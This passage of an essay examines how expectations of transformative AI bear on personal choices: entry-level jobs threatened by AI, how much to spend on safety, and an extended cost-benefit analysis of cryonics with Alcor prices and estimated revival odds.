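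Miller argues that employment can look healthy until firms reorganise, because they first add AI to their old routines and have people check the results. He also predicts an earlier sign, fewer openings for beginners, which makes his forecast easier to test. Those openings could disappear even before AI is good enough to do the work. In an online comment, he noted that training takes time and firing is expensive, so an employer who expects AI to do a job soon may never fill it.

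In August 2025 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published some evidence of this in a study of American payroll records, known as "Canaries". They found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, while employment of older workers had not fallen. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, linked to the study's August 2026 update when he wrote of difficulties in "certain pockets of the labor market". But exposure is hard to measure. As the economist Jed Kolko told EconoFact (2026), an exposed task may be one that AI takes over or one that it helps a person do better.

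Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI threatens mathematicians more than people in many other academic disciplines. He has also heard colleagues in several fields wonder whether their research careers are nearly over. These are anecdotes, but they are relevant because Miller's argument about education depends on expectations. A student who hears such doubts from a supervisor may choose another career before any university cuts jobs.

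Furman believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. He had been a junior staffer there under President Clinton, tracking data and drafting memos, and he thinks AI directed by senior staff could do 95% of that job. AI could not do the chair's job, which consists largely of briefing the President, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings.

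How safe a job is depends on the kind of work, and neither rank nor intelligence offers much protection. Furman thinks most juniors at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are safer than even some senior economists at his old council, who mostly write analysis on a computer. This distinction is more useful to a student than a list of safe professions, because two jobs that hire the same graduates can have very different prospects.

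It also exposes a problem for beginners. Furman says he would not be the person he is without his junior years and the mentors he had then, so doing work that AI could do helped prepare him for the job it can't. Employers used to train beginners cheaply because beginners did useful work while they learned. Suppose a beginner earns $60,000 a year and produces memos worth $50,000, so the training costs the employer $10,000. If AI cuts the value of those memos to $5,000, the same training costs $55,000, and the beginner may still leave for another firm once trained.

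Beginners could cover the cost of their training by accepting much lower wages, as apprentices once did, or governments could subsidise their jobs. But a low-paid apprenticeship is another investment in human capital, and it has to earn back its cost before AI can do the senior job too. Miller expects firms to train fewer people and fewer people to want training. A beginner who has a choice should take a job that includes sitting in on meetings over one that pays slightly more for writing memos.

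## How much should they spend on staying alive until it comes?

The physical jobs that may outlast office work are also more likely to kill workers. Miller predicted in 2008 that believers in the Singularity would spend more on safety, including safer cars and safer physical work. The Kurzweil Library gives his example of machines that make construction less dangerous. The economics behind his prediction can also help readers decide how much to spend.

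The usual formula is

most a person should pay = value of survival × cut in the risk of death.

Suppose someone values the rest of an ordinary life at $10 million. They need not own that much, because the figure only describes how they trade money against small risks. If a safer car cuts their chance of dying in a crash by 1 in 5,000, it is worth an extra $2,000 to them. (Apart from the prices of cryonics, the numbers in this section's examples are illustrations and not Miller's.)

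A Singularity changes the value of survival. Let a long, rich life after a good Singularity be worth $50 million, and a life that AI ends in ten years $2.5 million. The savings table gave extinction a probability of 20%, abundance 30%, and the other two outcomes 50% between them. With those probabilities, survival is worth

0.2 × $2.5 million + 0.3 × $50 million + 0.5 × $10 million = $20.5 million,

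and the safer car is worth $4,100. If the chance of extinction rises to 90% and the others shrink in proportion, survival is worth $4.75 million and the car only $950.

Hope for a good Singularity and fear of extinction are both reasons to save less, but hope is a reason to spend more on safety and fear is a reason to spend less. In this example, believers should spend more than other people only if they put the chance of survival above one third. Miller later put it at ten to forty percent, a range that includes values above and below one third, so his 2008 prediction fits optimists best. The prediction also depends on the $50 million figure. A reader who would value life after a good Singularity no more than an ordinary old age gets $8.5 million from the first calculation, and should spend slightly less on safety than someone who has never heard of the Singularity.

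The same formula gives the extra pay needed to compensate for dangerous work. If an electrician's yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000 higher than an office worker's, the job should pay at least $1,000 a year more to someone who values survival at $10 million, and $2,050 more to the believer in the first calculation. These amounts are small compared with losing a whole salary, so the danger alone is a weak reason to prefer an office job that AI may soon take over.

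In 2025 an online volunteer project began offering survival advice to people who expect the Singularity within 5 to 20 years. Its organisers put road accidents first among the risks, followed by drug overdoses, suicide, violence, infections, and heart disease and stroke. They recommend driving less, keeping phones out of reach while driving, and storing two weeks of food and water. Most of this is cheap enough to be worth doing even if someone doesn't expect a Singularity.

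The shorter forecast matters more for slow-acting measures. A safer car protects its driver from the first day, while a strict diet may mainly prevent a heart attack thirty years later. Someone who expects AI to cure heart disease in ten years has little reason to give up butter. Miller's readers in 2012 had a much better reason to do so, because Kurzweil's date was 33 years away.

### The shocking recommendation

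Some believers will die before the Singularity however carefully they live, and Miller recommended cryonics for them. This is almost certainly the "shocking" recommendation that Miller held back on page xix of the book, because the two-page article arguing that a Singularity makes cryonics a good bet ends by inviting readers to guess the recommendation.

Miller had already chosen cryonics for himself when he recommended it, but he also has ties to Alcor, which sells it. Smith College still lists him as a member of Alcor, and Alcor's Cryonics magazine lists him among the contributing writers in *The Age of EM* (2017).

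Wait But Why's *Why Cryonics Makes Sense* traces cryonics to Robert Ettinger, a physics professor who proposed in 1962 that people who die too soon for a cure should be frozen until one exists. Miller became interested much later. He had heard of the idea but did not trust human inventors to work out how to revive a frozen body, and he changed his mind because of AI.

In Cryonics, Miller imagined a biologist who laughs at cryonics because the technology is unimaginably far off. Miller would ask whether a million years of research would be enough, and then whether a computer will match a human scientist within eighty years. A biologist who answers yes to both has nearly lost the argument. If computing power doubles every year, as Miller assumed in his warning to academics, then only twenty years after the first such computer, a single AI could do a million years of research in one year.

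Slower progress barely weakens this argument. If each doubling takes two years, the wait grows from 100 years to 120, and a frozen person, unlike a saver or a student, can wait. But experiments on tissue take time no matter how fast the researcher thinks. The biologist also concedes a great deal with the first yes, because no amount of research can recover a memory if no trace of it remains in the brain.

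Miller thought a Singularity also removed several worries that put people off cryonics. He told people who feared waking up alone that 2045 was close enough for most members to have some family left. He considers people a valuable resource and expected space travel to become easy, so he rejected the complaint that the Earth is too crowded. He also thought a richer world would make revival cheaper, so Alcor would need to save less for each patient. He offered Alcor the slogan "don't die and miss out on the Singularity."

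Hanson doubts the sudden intelligence explosion that Miller describes, but according to Cryonics magazine he has been an Alcor member since 1995. A person can evidently find cryonics worthwhile without expecting such an explosion.

### What chance of revival would be enough

Alcor charges at least $220,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 for a head, according to *Alcor vs Cryonics Institute*. Members also pay yearly dues of $15 times their age when they join. Most cover the large sum with life insurance. Someone who joins at 40 and dies at 80 pays $24,000 in dues, so preserving the whole body costs $244,000 in all, ignoring interest and the insurer's margin. If revival is worth $10 million to them, the purchase breaks even at a chance of

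$244,000 ÷ $10,000,000 ≈ 2.4%.

For preserving the head alone, the required chance of revival is about 1%. Someone who values revival at only $1 million, perhaps because they dread living among strangers, would need a 24% chance to justify preserving the whole body.

A 2.4% chance of revival is harder to reach than it sounds, because four things must all go right. The brain must be in good condition, the organisation must last, the technology must arrive, and somebody must choose to use it. If each has a 40% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of revival is 2.6% and the purchase is barely worth the price. At 30% each, the chance falls to 0.8%, which is too low to justify preserving even the head alone.

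Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who works on nanotechnology, is far more confident. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, he puts the chance of success at 85% or higher. But he assumes that the preservation is good and that the technology needed for revival will arrive more or less as expected, and he sets aside dystopian futures, so his estimate excludes most of the ways cryonics could fail. He has also sat on the board of Alcor since 1998.

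Young members need a higher chance of revival than older ones to justify the cost. Suppose a 30-year-old wants cover only for the next 20 years, because she expects a Singularity by then, and her chance of dying in that time is 3%. She pays $9,000 in dues and about $6,600 for insurance (3% of $220,000). She will probably never use what she has paid for, so the chance of revival has to be at least 5.2% to justify the cost. The insurance figure is realistic, since *The Total Cost of Biostasis* mentions premiums as low as $30 a month, or $7,200 over 20 years, for healthy young customers of the European provider Tomorrow Biostasis. Those premiums are for temporary policies, so she may reach old age without cover if she is wrong about the date.

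The risk of extinction also raises the chance of revival needed to justify the expense, since frozen people would die with everyone else. At Miller's later odds, the member who joins at 40 would need a chance of revival between 6% and 24% if humanity survives. But that range is too high because, as with a bet that the asteroid will miss, losing the money matters less if everyone is about to die. The $220,000 would otherwise go to heirs, who would lose only a few years' use of it if AI were about to kill them too.

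Prices have also gone up. In 2022 Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* set the whole-body minimum at $200,000, of which $115,000 went into a trust for long-term care. A member who insures for exactly the minimum may later fall short. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $35,000, but that excludes a team to wait at the bedside and begin cooling immediately after death. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* puts the bill with such a team at $113,000 for a member who pays annual dues.

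Even a bedside team can't help much with a sudden death far from a hospital. R. Michael Perry, who had written a column for Alcor's magazine since 1990, was killed in a street accident at 78, the Cryonics Society reported. Cryonics is therefore no substitute for careful driving, because deaths in crashes are among those it handles worst.

### Ice, cracks and what a brain retains

Nobody has revived a frozen human. Supporters reply that this is no surprise, because cryonics is a bet on future medicine. But that also means nobody can yet check whether the roughly 500 people in storage worldwide (Fortune, 2024) are preserved well enough to be revived. The available evidence comes from organs, tissue and simpler animals.

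Ice crystals damage tissue, so cryonics organisations pump in protective chemicals that let it cool into a glassy solid, a process called vitrification. Merkle cites a rabbit kidney that survived this, and simple organisms that kept their memories. In February 2026 Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* quoted Alcor's latest results with pig kidneys. About 40% of the kidneys vitrified with minimal ice, and the rest formed small crystals in the part that the chemicals reach least easily. Alcor is also developing slices of brain tissue that can live for two to three weeks in an incubator. It hopes to show that they still work after being vitrified and rewarmed, which would be more relevant to cryonics than any result with kidneys.

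Warming a vitrified organ is harder than cooling it, because it usually has to warm about ten times as fast as it cooled, or tiny crystals inside it will grow. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found a way to do this by filling the blood vessels with magnetic particles and heating the particles with a radio-frequency field, but Cryonics magazine said in 2017 that the particles were too expensive to use on patients.

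Bodies can also crack in storage. In August 2026 a Swiss foundation received the first human-sized unit designed to reduce cracking by holding the whole body at an even, controlled temperature. The Cryonics Society notes that cracks may leave the microscopic information on either side intact but would make repair enormously harder.

How much the damage matters depends on whether it has erased the person. In *You Only Live Twice*, Yudkowsky compared the brain to a computer disk. Someone who wants to keep a disk's contents secret from all future technology should burn it, because overwriting may leave traces. By the same reasoning, he argued, chemicals and cold are not a secure way to erase a person. This is a good reply to anyone certain that cryonics must fail, but it does not show that enough of the person remains. A brain that spent hours without oxygen before cooling may have lost more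 than the brain of someone who died with a cryonics team waiting.

Miller was willing to give up the body. He reasoned that the atoms in a body change over a decade, so a person who already existed ten years ago must consist of the information in their brain, and a sufficiently detailed copy would really be them. He proposed that Alcor prepare to slice and scan its patients' brains if it could no longer keep them cold, and then bury the hard drives in the Arizona desert. He admitted that scanners in 2012 would miss most of the detail. A reader who thinks a copy would be somebody else has no reason to value this kind of revival.

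Chemical fixation suits Miller's approach because it preserves the brain's structure without deep cold. In *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI*, a writer paid by Nectome, which offers the procedure, says that preserved people could be stored in Arctic permafrost and stay preserved through power cuts or even the company's collapse. That would help with the second hurdle, the organisation's survival, which is a real concern. A commenter on *Less Dead*, a discussion of Nectome, called the company's revenue forecasts "wildly optimistic". But *The Total Cost of Biostasis* describes fixation as highly controversial within cryonics, and recommends it only to people who expect science to reverse it or who would accept life as an upload.

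### Who would revive them, and what else the money could do

Miller thought an AI far above human intelligence would revive all of Alcor's patients with trivial effort, provided that it valued human life. He has since become much less confident that it would. The writer for Nectome suggests that even an indifferent AI might keep preserved people as historical records or sell them to aliens, but doesn't put much hope in such stories.

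Revival could also go badly. Nectome's clients can leave instructions to be cremated if the world becomes too dangerous. If one revival in twenty were as bad as the rest were good, the average value of revival would fall by a tenth, and the break-even chance in the first calculation would rise from 2.4% to 2.7%. Signing up is not worthwhile at any price for people who think bad revivals are nearly as likely as good ones.

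A charity that could save a life for $5,000 would save about 49 people with $244,000, so someone who cares equally about strangers should give the money away. The writer for Nectome similarly concedes that anyone who can significantly reduce the risk of extinction from AI for the price of a preservation should do that first. Most people can't, and would more likely use the money for a bigger house, travel or a larger inheritance for their children. Compared with those, a small chance of another life can be good value, though cheap safety measures should still come first.

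Cryonics may also make people less impatient for superintelligence. Someone who expects to die in 2040 has a selfish reason to want it by 2039, even if a slower pace would be safer for everyone else. The writer for Nectome argues that people with a credible hope of revival can wait. The effect must be tiny with 500 people in storage, but it could matter if cryonics became common among people who build AI.

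### Children and other long commitments

Miller's article on cryonics has no advice on whether to have children, though its reply to the overpopulation argument implies that he would not discourage anyone from having them because of crowding. His reasoning about saving doesn't apply well to this decision, because a pension is useful only in retirement, while parents who want a child's company have it from the start. Even if AI kills everyone in ten years, they will have had that company for most of a childhood. A couple who want children mainly for support in old age are more like savers, and have less reason to have them if they expect either extinction or abundance.

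Some parents will worry more about their child's life being cut short than about what they would miss themselves, and calculating the parents' gains can't settle that concern. Waiting five years for better evidence also has risks. A saver can still save something afterwards, but a woman who is 39 now may no longer be able to have a child.

A person can sometimes postpone risky medical treatment, as Miller was inclined to do after his stroke. Suppose treatment carries a 10% chance of serious harm now, while waiting carries a 2% chance each year. Waiting is the better choice if a safe treatment arrives within about five years (1 − 0.98⁵ is 9.6%). After twenty years without one, the risk from waiting reaches 33%, so a patient who postpones treatment in the hope that AI will produce a safe one should decide in advance when to stop waiting.
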